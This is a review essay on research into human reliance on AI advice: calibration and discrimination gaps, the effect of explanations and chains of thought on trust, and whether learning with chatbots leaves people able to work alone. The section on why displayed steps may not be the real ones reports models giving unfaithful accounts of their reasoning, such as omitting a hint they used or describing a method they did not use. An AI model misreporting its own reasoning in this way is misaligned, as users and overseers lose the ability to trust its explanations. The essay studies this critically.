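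For each decision, Zonca and colleagues calculated the best answer a participant could have reached from the two judgements, the two confidence ratings, and what they could know about both parties' abilities. Participants adjusted to the different advisers, and advice generally made them more accurate, but by much less than it could have. They gave too much weight to their own judgement and often failed to apply what they knew about an adviser to the decision in front of them. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) compares this second error to granting that someone usually knows better, "but not in this particular case". Both errors persisted in the second experiment, where participants received an explicit description of the adviser's abilities and their own. The shortfall in accuracy was largest with the best advisers.

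Several differences could explain why people neglected good advice here but accepted bad advice from chatbots. Participants in the dot experiments had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas Shaw and Nave's participants could consult the chatbot before forming a view. But Jones and colleagues also had people answer first, and their models still changed many minds. The simulated advisers also offered only a line and a confidence rating, while the chatbots gave reasons in fluent prose. Jones and colleagues found that a conversation with a model was much more persuasive than a bare statement of its recommended answer. Models were also more persuasive than human advisers, at 83% compared with 65%.

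The same person can both underuse an assistant and trust it too much. Shaw and Nave's participants did not open the chatbot on nearly half of the puzzles, but when they did open it, they believed most of what it told them. A general warning to trust AI less might reduce the excessive trust, but it would probably make the underuse worse.

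## Explanations and displayed reasoning that raise trust

People would get more from an assistant if they trusted it most when it was most likely to be right. When a language model picks an answer from A to D, it assigns a probability to each letter, and answers with a high probability tend to be right more often. These probabilities could help users decide how much to trust an answer, but users normally see only the text, which may sound equally sure whether the probability is high or low.

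### Two gaps between models and their readers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of this information readers pick up. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on 350 exam-style multiple-choice questions each and GPT-4o mini on 336 trivia questions. All three models are weak by the standards of December 2026. For multiple-choice questions, a model's "confidence" was the probability it assigned to the letter it chose. For trivia, the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and recorded the probability it assigned to "true". In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

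The calibration gap is the difference between how closely the model's confidence matches its accuracy and how closely the readers' confidence does. To calculate it, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, such as 80% to 90%, and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / N) × |conf(Bₘ) − acc(Bₘ)|

Here N is the number of answers, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence and acc(Bₘ) is the share that are right. A score of 0 is perfect.

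The discrimination gap is the difference in how well the two sets of confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. The measure is the area under the curve (AUC):

AUC = (1 / (N₊ × N₋)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ I(Cᵢ > Cⱼ)

The formula compares each of the N₊ right answers with each of the N₋ wrong ones. I is 1 when the right answer has the higher confidence and 0 otherwise, so the AUC is the share of pairs ranked correctly. Random confidence ratings give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

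A reader can do well on ECE and badly on AUC, or the reverse. Suppose five of ten answers are right. A reader who gives each answer a 50% chance of being right has an ECE of 0 but an AUC of 0.5 (counting ties as half), because they know how often the model is right but not which answers are right. A reader who gives the right answers 90% and the wrong ones 80% has a perfect AUC of 1 but a poor ECE of 0.45.

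| Model | ECE, model | ECE, readers | AUC, model | AUC, readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

On the multiple-choice questions, readers mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. The calibration gap for trivia was small, at 0.024. The discrimination gap was large for all three models. Given one right and one wrong answer, readers rated the right one higher only about 59% or 60% of the time.

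The choice of questions may explain some of the overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues chose many questions on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-4o mini got 63% of the selected trivia right, compared with 85% of a larger sample. A reader who expected its usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. But this can't explain the result for PaLM 2, which was about as accurate on the selected questions as on the full set, and it doesn't directly explain the readers' poor discrimination.

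### Longer explanations and uncertain wording

In a second experiment, 179 other people read explanations of three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest gave only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, as easy-to-read sentences do, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest.

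The explanations also began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and this wording strongly affected readers' confidence. The researchers had varied it without regard to the model's actual confidence. To estimate the effect of accurate wording, they kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match that confidence. Readers' AUC was then between 0.65 and 0.69, and their ECE fell to 0.150, 0.225 and 0.111 for the three models. This was a simulation, and the researchers chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.649 instead of 0.694, still above the 0.589 for ordinary explanations.

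Knowing when to doubt the model did not make people's own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Someone who suspects that B is wrong still has to choose between A, C and D, and few participants knew the subjects well enough to choose correctly.

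Instructing a model to sound unsure can also change the answer it gives. For a physics question whose answer was A, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 for a very short explanation of why it was not sure of A. The output ended by naming D as the correct answer.

Even a perfectly worded statement of a model's confidence can be only as informative as the confidence itself. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), published AUC values for how well models' confidence separates right from wrong answers to factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. At that level, a model that withheld doubtful answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% would also withhold more than half of its right answers.

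Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why explanations sound more certain than the model's numerical confidence warrants. Developers train models to give answers that people prefer, and people prefer long, detailed ones. Also, once a text contains an answer, the most likely continuation may be an argument for it. Their own prompt encouraged this by giving the model its answer and asking for an explanation.

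### An older hope about explanations

Well before chatbots became popular, many researchers hoped that people would catch an AI's mistakes if it explained its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) identifies a problem with the evidence for this. In the earlier studies it reviews, explanations made people more accurate, but the AI alone would have been more accurate still. In one study of fake reviews, people alone got 51% right, the AI got 87%, and people with the AI's help got 75%. Anything that makes people agree with such an AI more often will raise their scores, including an explanation they haven't read.

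Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, which was either highlighting on influential words or phrases in the reviews or a short argument written by a person for the logic questions. After screening, about 100 people remained in each condition.

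People were more accurate with the AI's help than either they or the AI were alone, but adding explanations did not measurably improve their accuracy. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when the AI also explained its choice. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, which tended to raise accuracy when the advice was right and lower it when the advice was wrong.

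Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, an explanation of its choice raised people's accuracy by about 5%. People working alone easily avoided most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews, and participants learned after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people saw some obvious mistakes and became more careful.

### Finding faults in a displayed chain of thought

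A chain of thought gives a reader more to check than highlighted words do, because it is a series of claims. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice errors planted in such chains. Each of 800 online workers saw one picture and description of a social situation, a verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the reasoning for it. GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, had generated the original reasoning. The researchers left some chains intact, removed an important step from others, and added a contradiction or an invented detail to the rest. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, and rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

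| Reasoning | Flagged as containing an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People caught about two-thirds of the contradictions and fabrications. Those who spotted an error of any kind trusted the system less, giving it an average rating of 1.99, compared with 3.12 among those who missed one, which was almost the same as the rating from people who had read intact reasoning. Missing steps were much harder to notice because there was no faulty sentence to point to. They were also the most common flaw when Park and colleagues examined the unaltered reasoning of six newer models, although some of those steps may have been too obvious to state.

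Even intact reasoning received a trust rating below the middle of the scale, so these results don't show blind trust. But the results may overstate how many errors people find in ordinary use, because the researchers asked everyone whether there was an error.

The researchers also varied the tone, using words such as "perhaps" or "definitely". Participants flagged 50.4% of hedged chains, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones, while agreement and trust barely changed. Those rates average about 46%, compared with 58% for the three kinds of flawed chain, so the tone figures probably include intact chains. Fewer false alarms may therefore explain part of the drop from hedged to confident chains.

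### Judging answers to problems that readers can't solve

A reader who can't solve a problem may need the AI's reasoning most. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited 125 people who had finished high school and gave each of them eight problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek R1, a model that writes a long chain of thought, had answered half of each person's problems correctly. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether its answer was right. They were split into five groups of 25, and each group saw something different alongside the problem.

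| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and summary of the chain | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and a case for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and cases for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The paper's results only weakly support its abstract's claim that one-sided explanations made people accept answers regardless of whether they were right. They do not support the same claim about chains of thought, since the full chain of thought increased acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which the paper calls "false trust", was highest (47.3%) among people who saw no explanation.

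People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw the cases for and against, and showing both is a sensible thing to try. But each percentage in the table comes from only about 100 judgements, so differences of less than about 13 points could easily be chance. The differences from the answer-only group in how often people accepted wrong answers are all smaller than that.

People who found a chain of thought helpful judged the answers less accurately than people who found it unhelpful, with 55.8% of their judgements correct compared with 66.7%. They also accepted more of the answers, 86.7% compared with 35.6%.

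### Why the displayed steps may not be the real ones

Sun's doctoral thesis (Copenhagen, 2026), *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes three qualities of an explanation. It is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the output, plausible if people find it coherent, and useful if it helps them do something, such as decide more accurately. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, so even a reader who follows every step may not learn how the model reached its answer.

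Palod and colleagues asked participants whether an explanation had helped them understand how the AI, R1, reached its answer. One-sided cases for the answer did best, with 83.0% of responses favourable, compared with 56.5% for R1's actual chain of thought. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote those cases after R1 had answered, so they couldn't be a record of what R1 did.

A real chain of thought influences the answer because the model computes the answer partly from that text. But the model does an enormous amount of calculation for each token, and almost none of it appears in the text. Training that rewards right answers doesn't directly reward an accurate description of how the model found them. Palod and colleagues also cite experiments in which models produced correct answers after intermediate text that was meaningless to human readers.

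One way to test faithfulness is to put a hint in a question and see whether the model mentions it. When researchers at Anthropic did this in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of the cases where it had used it. The company's researchers had earlier found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two separate pathways, but when asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

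Users of commercial chatbots may be further removed from the model's computation, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic usually show a summary of the chain of thought instead of the chain itself.

How much it matters that an explanation describes how the model actually reached its output depends on what the reader wants to know. For a patient who asks whether a 2% chance of disease is correct, "because the disease is rare" is a good reason even if the model arrived at 2% in some other way, because she can check it against the facts. Someone who wants to know whether a model rejected their loan application because of their race needs the actual cause, and a well-argued explanation that gave a different one would mislead them.

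### The argument against giving users reasons

Oliver Lack and four colleagues argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that people should stop asking models for such reasons. They have no objection to developers using chains of thought to make models more accurate. Their concern is with what happens when users read them:

1. A chain of thought contains phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence", which make the program look like something that thinks. This resembles the ELIZA effect, but Lack and his colleagues don't believe it is enough to make people defer. People think too, and nobody asks a random person to calculate a drug dose.
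2. Many users also regard computers as more precise and objective than people. A program that seems both to think and to be free of human error looks like an epistemic authority, a source whose judgement one has reason to prefer to one's own.
3. Users may then let its judgement replace their own weighing of the evidence, as patients often do with a doctor.
4. This is legitimate only if they understand well enough what the system can and cannot do. An unfaithful chain of thought doesn't give them that understanding, though it may make them feel they have it.

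Lack and colleagues cite a study in which an AI's explanation contradicted known medical facts and some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

They would rather have doctors rely on clinical trials, which could justify using an AI tool just as they justify using a drug that nobody fully understands. This is a good answer for a tool with one fixed job, but it is less helpful for someone who asks a chatbot an unusual question that no trial has covered.

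The paper reports no new experiment, and Lack and his colleagues acknowledge that the evidence about everyday use is still largely anecdotal. They add that even if every chain of thought were faithful, reading one would not necessarily lead anyone to reject a wrong answer, and that they know of no evidence that it does.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions that help

There is evidence that some of what models show helps people reject wrong answers, whether or not it is faithful. In a preregistered experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from an invented model called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's responses with ChatGPT and the search tool Perplexity, and varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether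 it came with links to sources.

As in Bansal and colleagues' study, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. When the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, people relied on the answer less than when they got no explanation. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so this result depends on very few questions. But it fits Park and colleagues' findings, and it is a reason to show users explanations, since they can't spot a contradiction in a bare answer.

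A contradiction is still only a rough guide to whether a verdict is wrong. In Park and colleagues' experiment, the verdict could be right even when the reasoning was flawed, so someone who spotted the flaw might have rejected a correct verdict.

Sources help more reliably if people read them. In *Show me the evidence*, a study included in Sun's thesis, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess verdicts by Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small AI model, on eight claims from fact-checking websites. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. On the same page, everyone could open two documents containing the evidence the model had used.

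Participants accepted 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. Most of them (64%) opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, people followed links to outside sources only 10% to 28% of the time. Lack and colleagues cite a rate of less than 1% for people who see an AI summary in a Google search. The documents were one click away and the participants were being paid to assess the AI, which probably made them check more often.

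However, the explanations made people less likely to open all the documents. Of the people who saw no explanation, 83% opened them all, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw one. Some people apparently treated the explanation as a substitute for the evidence. Others compared the two, and one participant wrote that reading the explanations sometimes revealed "errors in the AI's logic".

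The study's design may partly explain the low acceptance of wrong verdicts. Participants could either accept a verdict or choose "do more research", which had no downside for them and didn't require them to find a mistake. The researchers had first asked whether each claim was true, but early testers often read the documents and paid little attention to the AI.

These experiments suggest that a rule against giving users reasons would be too broad. Lack and colleagues' warning applies best to readers who have nothing to compare the reasons with. A lawyer with the court decision open beside the chatbot is better off with an explanation, because they can use it to find the relevant passage.

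### Questioning polished outputs in ordinary use

Participants in these experiments had to judge the AI's answers, whereas ordinary users can accept an output without considering whether it is right. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined what users do when nobody asks them to check. Anthropic used automated, privacy-preserving software to analyse 9,830 multi-turn Claude.ai conversations from one week in January 2026. It recorded whether each contained any of 11 behaviours that it considers signs of skilled use, such as clarifying a goal, checking a fact or asking the model to explain its reasoning.

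In 1,209 of the conversations (12.3%), Claude produced what the company calls an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. Users gave more direction in these conversations but questioned the results less.

| Behaviour | Difference when Claude produced an artifact |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 percentage points |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 |
| Providing examples | +13.4 |
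| Questioning Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checking facts | −3.7 |
| Identifying missing context | −5.2 |

Anthropic suggests that users may treat work that looks finished as if it were finished. That would fit the effect of longer explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, but the company compared conversations that produced an artifact with those that didn't, rather than polished outputs with rough ones. People probably use the two kinds of conversation for different tasks, and facts matter less in the layout of a web page, for example, than in a legal analysis. The software also couldn't detect checking that happened outside the conversation, such as running a program and finding that it crashes, which is a better test than asking Claude to explain the code.

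## Learning with a chatbot and being tested without it

People need some knowledge of a subject to catch an AI's mistakes about it. Many now get that knowledge from chatbots, and they may remember less of it than they expect. Researchers can measure how much people remember by taking the chatbot away and asking them to explain something, solve a problem or judge a new case.

### What explaining exposes

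In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil gave a name to people's tendency to overrate their grasp of how things work: the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener.
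3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them, showing how each step caused the next.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than they had before. They overrated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. This makes sense, because someone who tries to recall the capital of Peru finds out at once whether they know it. But most people can picture the slider and teeth of a zipper, which can feel like an explanation until they have to say what makes the teeth lock.

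*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect it, not how short-range radio works. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, people may also feel they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI, so this illusion of knowledge should grow as answers become easier to get.

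Hills also lists explaining something in one's own words among the things people can do when they understand why it is so. Reading someone else's explanation is a much weaker test, because the writer has already supplied the steps. A patient who reads that her chance of disease is 2% "because the disease is rare" may feel that she understands. She will find out whether she does if her husband asks why rarity matters when the test catches 99% of cases.

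### A summary or a list of links

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), by marketing professors Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, reports seven experiments with a total of 10,462 participants. People learned about a topic, such as how to grow a vegetable garden, from either a chatbot or a Google search, and then wrote advice on it for a friend. They could ask as many further questions or follow as many links as they liked.

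Melumad and Yun judged the depth of people's knowledge by asking participants how much they had learned, having other people evaluate the results, and using software to analyse the texts, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*. The chatbot group's advice was shorter and more generic, and contained fewer facts. In one experiment, 1,501 people read the advice without knowing where it came from and found the chatbot group's advice less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy. They were also less willing to follow it, as infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports.

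Melumad and Yun gave both groups the same facts in another experiment, to test whether the chatbot group's knowledge was shallower simply because the chatbot had offered a narrower range of facts. Tech.co's *Yet Another Study Shows That AI Use Makes You Less Knowledgeable* reports that the chatbot group's knowledge was still shallower. Melumad and Yun's explanation is that people who follow links have to find the relevant material and combine it themselves, while a summary does this for them.

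Advice to a friend is an imperfect measure of knowledge, because its length and detail also depend on how hard the writer tries. The chatbot group put less effort into writing. According to PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice, so they had little reason to write down everything they knew. The chatbot group also spent less time learning, according to *Is AI making us stupid?*, a review of research on AI and thinking by Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026). Some of the difference may therefore be due to time spent rather than to the format. But people use chatbots partly to save time, so an experiment that forced both groups to spend equally long would be less like ordinary use.

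The chatbot group also felt that they had learned less, which is some evidence against the idea that chatbots mainly create an illusion of knowledge. They could still have overestimated how much they learned, but they were right that it was less.

### Estimating one's own score

A more direct test of self-knowledge is to ask people how many questions they think they got right. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave people 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. In Study 1, 246 people had ChatGPT (GPT-4o) beside the questions and had to send it at least one message about each. In Study 2, 245 people had ChatGPT and 207 worked alone, and the researchers promised a bonus for accurately estimating their scores.

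| Group | Average score | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with ChatGPT | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.52 |
| Study 2, with ChatGPT | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Study 2, without AI | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

AI users overrated themselves by about four questions, as most accounts of this research report, and people without AI overrated themselves by about the same amount. Study 2 therefore gives little reason to think that ChatGPT made people's estimates worse, although ChatGPT clearly didn't correct them.

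The AI users may instead have misjudged their scores mostly because they overestimated ChatGPT. After Study 1, their average guess was that ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.7 of the questions, but it averaged 13.65. About 59% of them said they relied on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. Someone who does this and believes that ChatGPT gets nearly 18 right will naturally estimate their own score at about 17. The leading models of December 2026 are much stronger than GPT-4o, so people who relied on one in the same way might well underestimate their scores.

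AI users could barely tell which of their answers were wrong. Their average confidence was 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. Their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. Steyvers and colleagues found a similar AUC when people judged a model's answers.

Participants in Study 1 who reported more technical understanding on an AI literacy questionnaire scored no better on the test and overestimated their scores slightly more. Technical understanding accounted for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation (a correlation of 0.21). The correlations for critical appraisal of AI and practical skill with it were smaller and could be due to chance. Participants rated their own knowledge, so people who rate themselves generously on everything could produce the same pattern. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, said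 in HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that AI literacy may be too technical to help people use these systems well.

People sometimes underestimate how well they will do on a test. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, participants in all five conditions did better on a final test than they had predicted. The group without AI underestimated its score by 0.93 questions and the group with ordinary AI access by 0.53, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Whether people overestimate or underestimate themselves probably depends a good deal on how hard the test is and what they have to predict.

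### Better practice, worse exam

Whether people have learned less matters more than whether they realise it. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested how AI affected learning among nearly a thousand students in mathematics classes at a Turkish high school. Some practised with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, some with a chatbot tutor that gave hints instead of answers, and some without AI. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4. All then took a test on the same material without AI.

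| Group | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Test score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% more | about the same |

These are relative differences. If students who had worked alone averaged 50 marks, a 17% drop would mean an average of about 41 or 42. The tutor's large advantage in practice produced no clear gain on the test. A teacher who saw only the practice results would conclude that both chatbots were helping a great deal, and the tutor most of all.

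The obvious explanation is that students who could get answers from the plain chatbot did less of the thinking that practice is for. Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton that people who use such tools as a crutch may not build the skills they need to use them effectively later. The two chatbots also differed in accuracy. The tutor's hidden instructions included the solutions, while the plain chatbot had to work them out and was right only about half the time, so some of its users may have learned wrong methods. A current model would rarely fail at high-school mathematics, but students could still copy its answers.

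### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied adults who already had the basic skills for the task. They recruited 52 people who programmed in Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. Everyone was given two tasks that required Trio, and half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write complete solutions. After at most 35 minutes, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

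The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin describe this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 is about 15% of 27. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster on average, because some people spent a long time writing to the assistant. Everyone in the AI group completed the second task, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging, or finding and fixing errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, so they had more practice. Debugging is also one of the main skills a programmer needs to check AI-written code.

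Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI group and identified six styles of use.

| What people did | Number of people | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
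| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 33%, and the 12 in the last three averaged 69%. The group without AI averaged roughly two-thirds, so the people who used the assistant to understand Trio learned about as much as those who worked alone.

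This table is the most interesting part of the study, but the evidence behind it is weak. The 86% comes from two people. Participants also chose their own style, so the better programmers may have asked about concepts, and they might have done well on the quiz with any style. Researchers would have to assign people to styles at random to find out whether the style makes the difference.

The people who worked alone also rated their own learning higher. As in Melumad and Yun's experiments, AI users seem to have had some idea of what they had missed.

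Shen and Tamkin had trouble keeping the group without AI from using it. In their first pilot study, 35% of that group used AI anyway, and about a quarter did in the next pilot despite explicit warnings. The researchers changed recruitment platforms and used screen recordings to check that people in the main study followed the rules. They expect people to learn even less with coding agents, which need fewer instructions from the user. Such agents have become much more capable since the experiment.

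### A month of judging news

Students and programmers in these experiments were learning something new. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab studied a skill that people already had to some degree, telling real news from fake. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, followed 67 people over four weeks, with sessions in weeks 0, 2 and 4. Each session had three parts:

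1. People judged four headlines with images alone. Two were real and two were AI-generated fakes.
2. They discussed the same four items with a chatbot, which used GPT-4o and Google search, and judged them again.
3. They judged four new items alone.

The chatbot was instructed to persuade people who were wrong and reinforce the judgement of people who were right. With its help, accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points. But in the third part, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, a drop of about 0.6 items per person out of four. Nearly all of the decline came from people mistaking fake items for real ones.

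MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes this as a decline from before the study started, but the comparison was with the end of the first session, after people had already talked to the chatbot. The first part of each session is a better test of lasting skill, because people had not used the study's chatbot for two weeks. Accuracy there was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0 (95% confidence interval from a 15.3-point fall to a 1.7-point rise), though in week 2 it had been slightly higher than at the start. The study therefore shows no improvement after a month of practice with AI, but it doesn't establish that people got worse.

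Rani and colleagues suggest that the sharper decline after the conversations could be partly due to short-term dependence or tiredness. People may also have become bored with the task by the third session. The study had no group that did the same task for a month without AI, which would have helped to separate these explanations. Of the 105 people who started, 28 dropped out, and the researchers excluded another 10 for failing attention checks.

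The researchers had tested the chatbot on 55 items and removed the six it got wrong, so it should have been right about nearly everything it discussed. People who were wrong at first changed their minds in 81% of conversations, and they were right to do so. Their reliance on the chatbot was therefore not over-reliance in the usual sense. If they lost anything, it was the ability to manage without it.

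Over the month, about a quarter of participants grew more confident that the chatbot was teaching them to spot fakes. The researchers sorted people into this group and four others by comparing their written comments from the first and last sessions. The groups are loosely defined, and the researchers use the same comment from one participant as an example of both a "growing skeptic" and a "dependency developer".

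Rani and colleagues also looked for features of the conversations that correlated with better detection later. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people did slightly worse during the conversation but better on new fakes afterwards (a correlation of 0.29). The researchers conclude that a chatbot should ask more and tell less. This may be right, but they examined 21 features, so a few correlations of this size would be likely by chance. Also, because the chatbot adapted to each person and had to correct those who were wrong, it may have asked more questions of people who were already good at the task.

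### Studies that found no harm

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, got a more favourable result when it compared chatbots with search engines on political questions. In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had 1,147 people in the UK research two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. About half used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model, and the others used a search engine. Everyone rated their agreement with true and false statements on a seven-point scale before and after doing the research.

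Both groups came to agree slightly more with the true statements and slightly less with the false ones, and the chatbot group took about two minutes less. In a separate study with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o either to argue for a randomly chosen side or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction made people's beliefs less accurate than the ordinary model did.

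The study by Luettgau and colleagues is good evidence against the fear that chatbots lead voters to believe falsehoods, but weaker evidence that chatbots and search are equally effective. The researchers decided in advance to treat differences of up to 0.05 as negligible. They estimated a difference of 0.02, but the 95% interval ran from −0.09 to 0.13, beyond that range in both directions. Researching a topic at all had an effect of 0.26 on the same scale, so the data are compatible with chatbots being anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about 50% more effective.

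The result doesn't contradict Melumad and Yun's. People only have to recognise a true statement to agree with it, and a good textbase is enough for that. Writing useful advice requires them to decide what matters, put it in order and fill the gaps. A summary could therefore be as good as links for recognising true statements but worse for writing advice. Luettgau and colleagues tested people soon after they had read the material, so their study can't show how much either group would have known a month later.

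Studies often find that students learn more with language models. According to *The calculator analogy*, four large meta-analyses from 2025 generally found this, though the effects on students' autonomy were smaller and less certain. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combined 12 randomised trials, with 955 students, that compared language models used as personal learning aids with other ways of studying. Students who had the models scored 0.53 standard deviations higher on knowledge, enough to move an average student to about the 70th percentile. But results varied so much between trials that the predicted effect in a new trial ranges from −0.81 to 1.88 standard deviations, or from serious harm to an enormous benefit. The review rates the certainty of this evidence as very low.

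Averages like these can hide the difference that Bastani and colleagues found. Their plain chatbot would look successful in any study that measured only work done with AI. Averaging the test results for their two chatbots would show a modest harm, which matches the effect of neither. A useful comparison has to record what the chatbot did for the student and whether the student could use it during the test.

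### Which uses left people able to work alone

In the experiments with better results, people usually still did the part of the work that the later test required. The Turkish students with the tutor had to solve the problems themselves, and the programmers who asked about concepts had to write and debug their own code. Cash and colleagues report early evidence that people can improve their later unaided work by using a model for feedback or by studying its output as an example to imitate. The worse results came mostly from people who received a finished answer, summary or program and didn't need to do anything more with it.

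This pattern fits older research on how people learn through practice, which is a better reason to believe it than any one of these experiments. Among the experiments that took the assistant away, only Bastani and colleagues' compared two kinds of help that the researchers chose, and its two chatbots also differed in accuracy. Shen and Tamkin's programmers chose their own ways of using the assistant, and the MIT chatbot's approach varied from person to person.

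The experiments were also short. The programmers spent at most 75 minutes, including the quiz. The MIT participants had three sessions of about 40 minutes, and the people who researched politics spent about 18 minutes reading. None of these studies can show what happens to someone who uses a chatbot every day for years. Most used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and better models may change the results in either direction. Students pick up fewer mistakes from better models, but users also have fewer reasons to step in and think.

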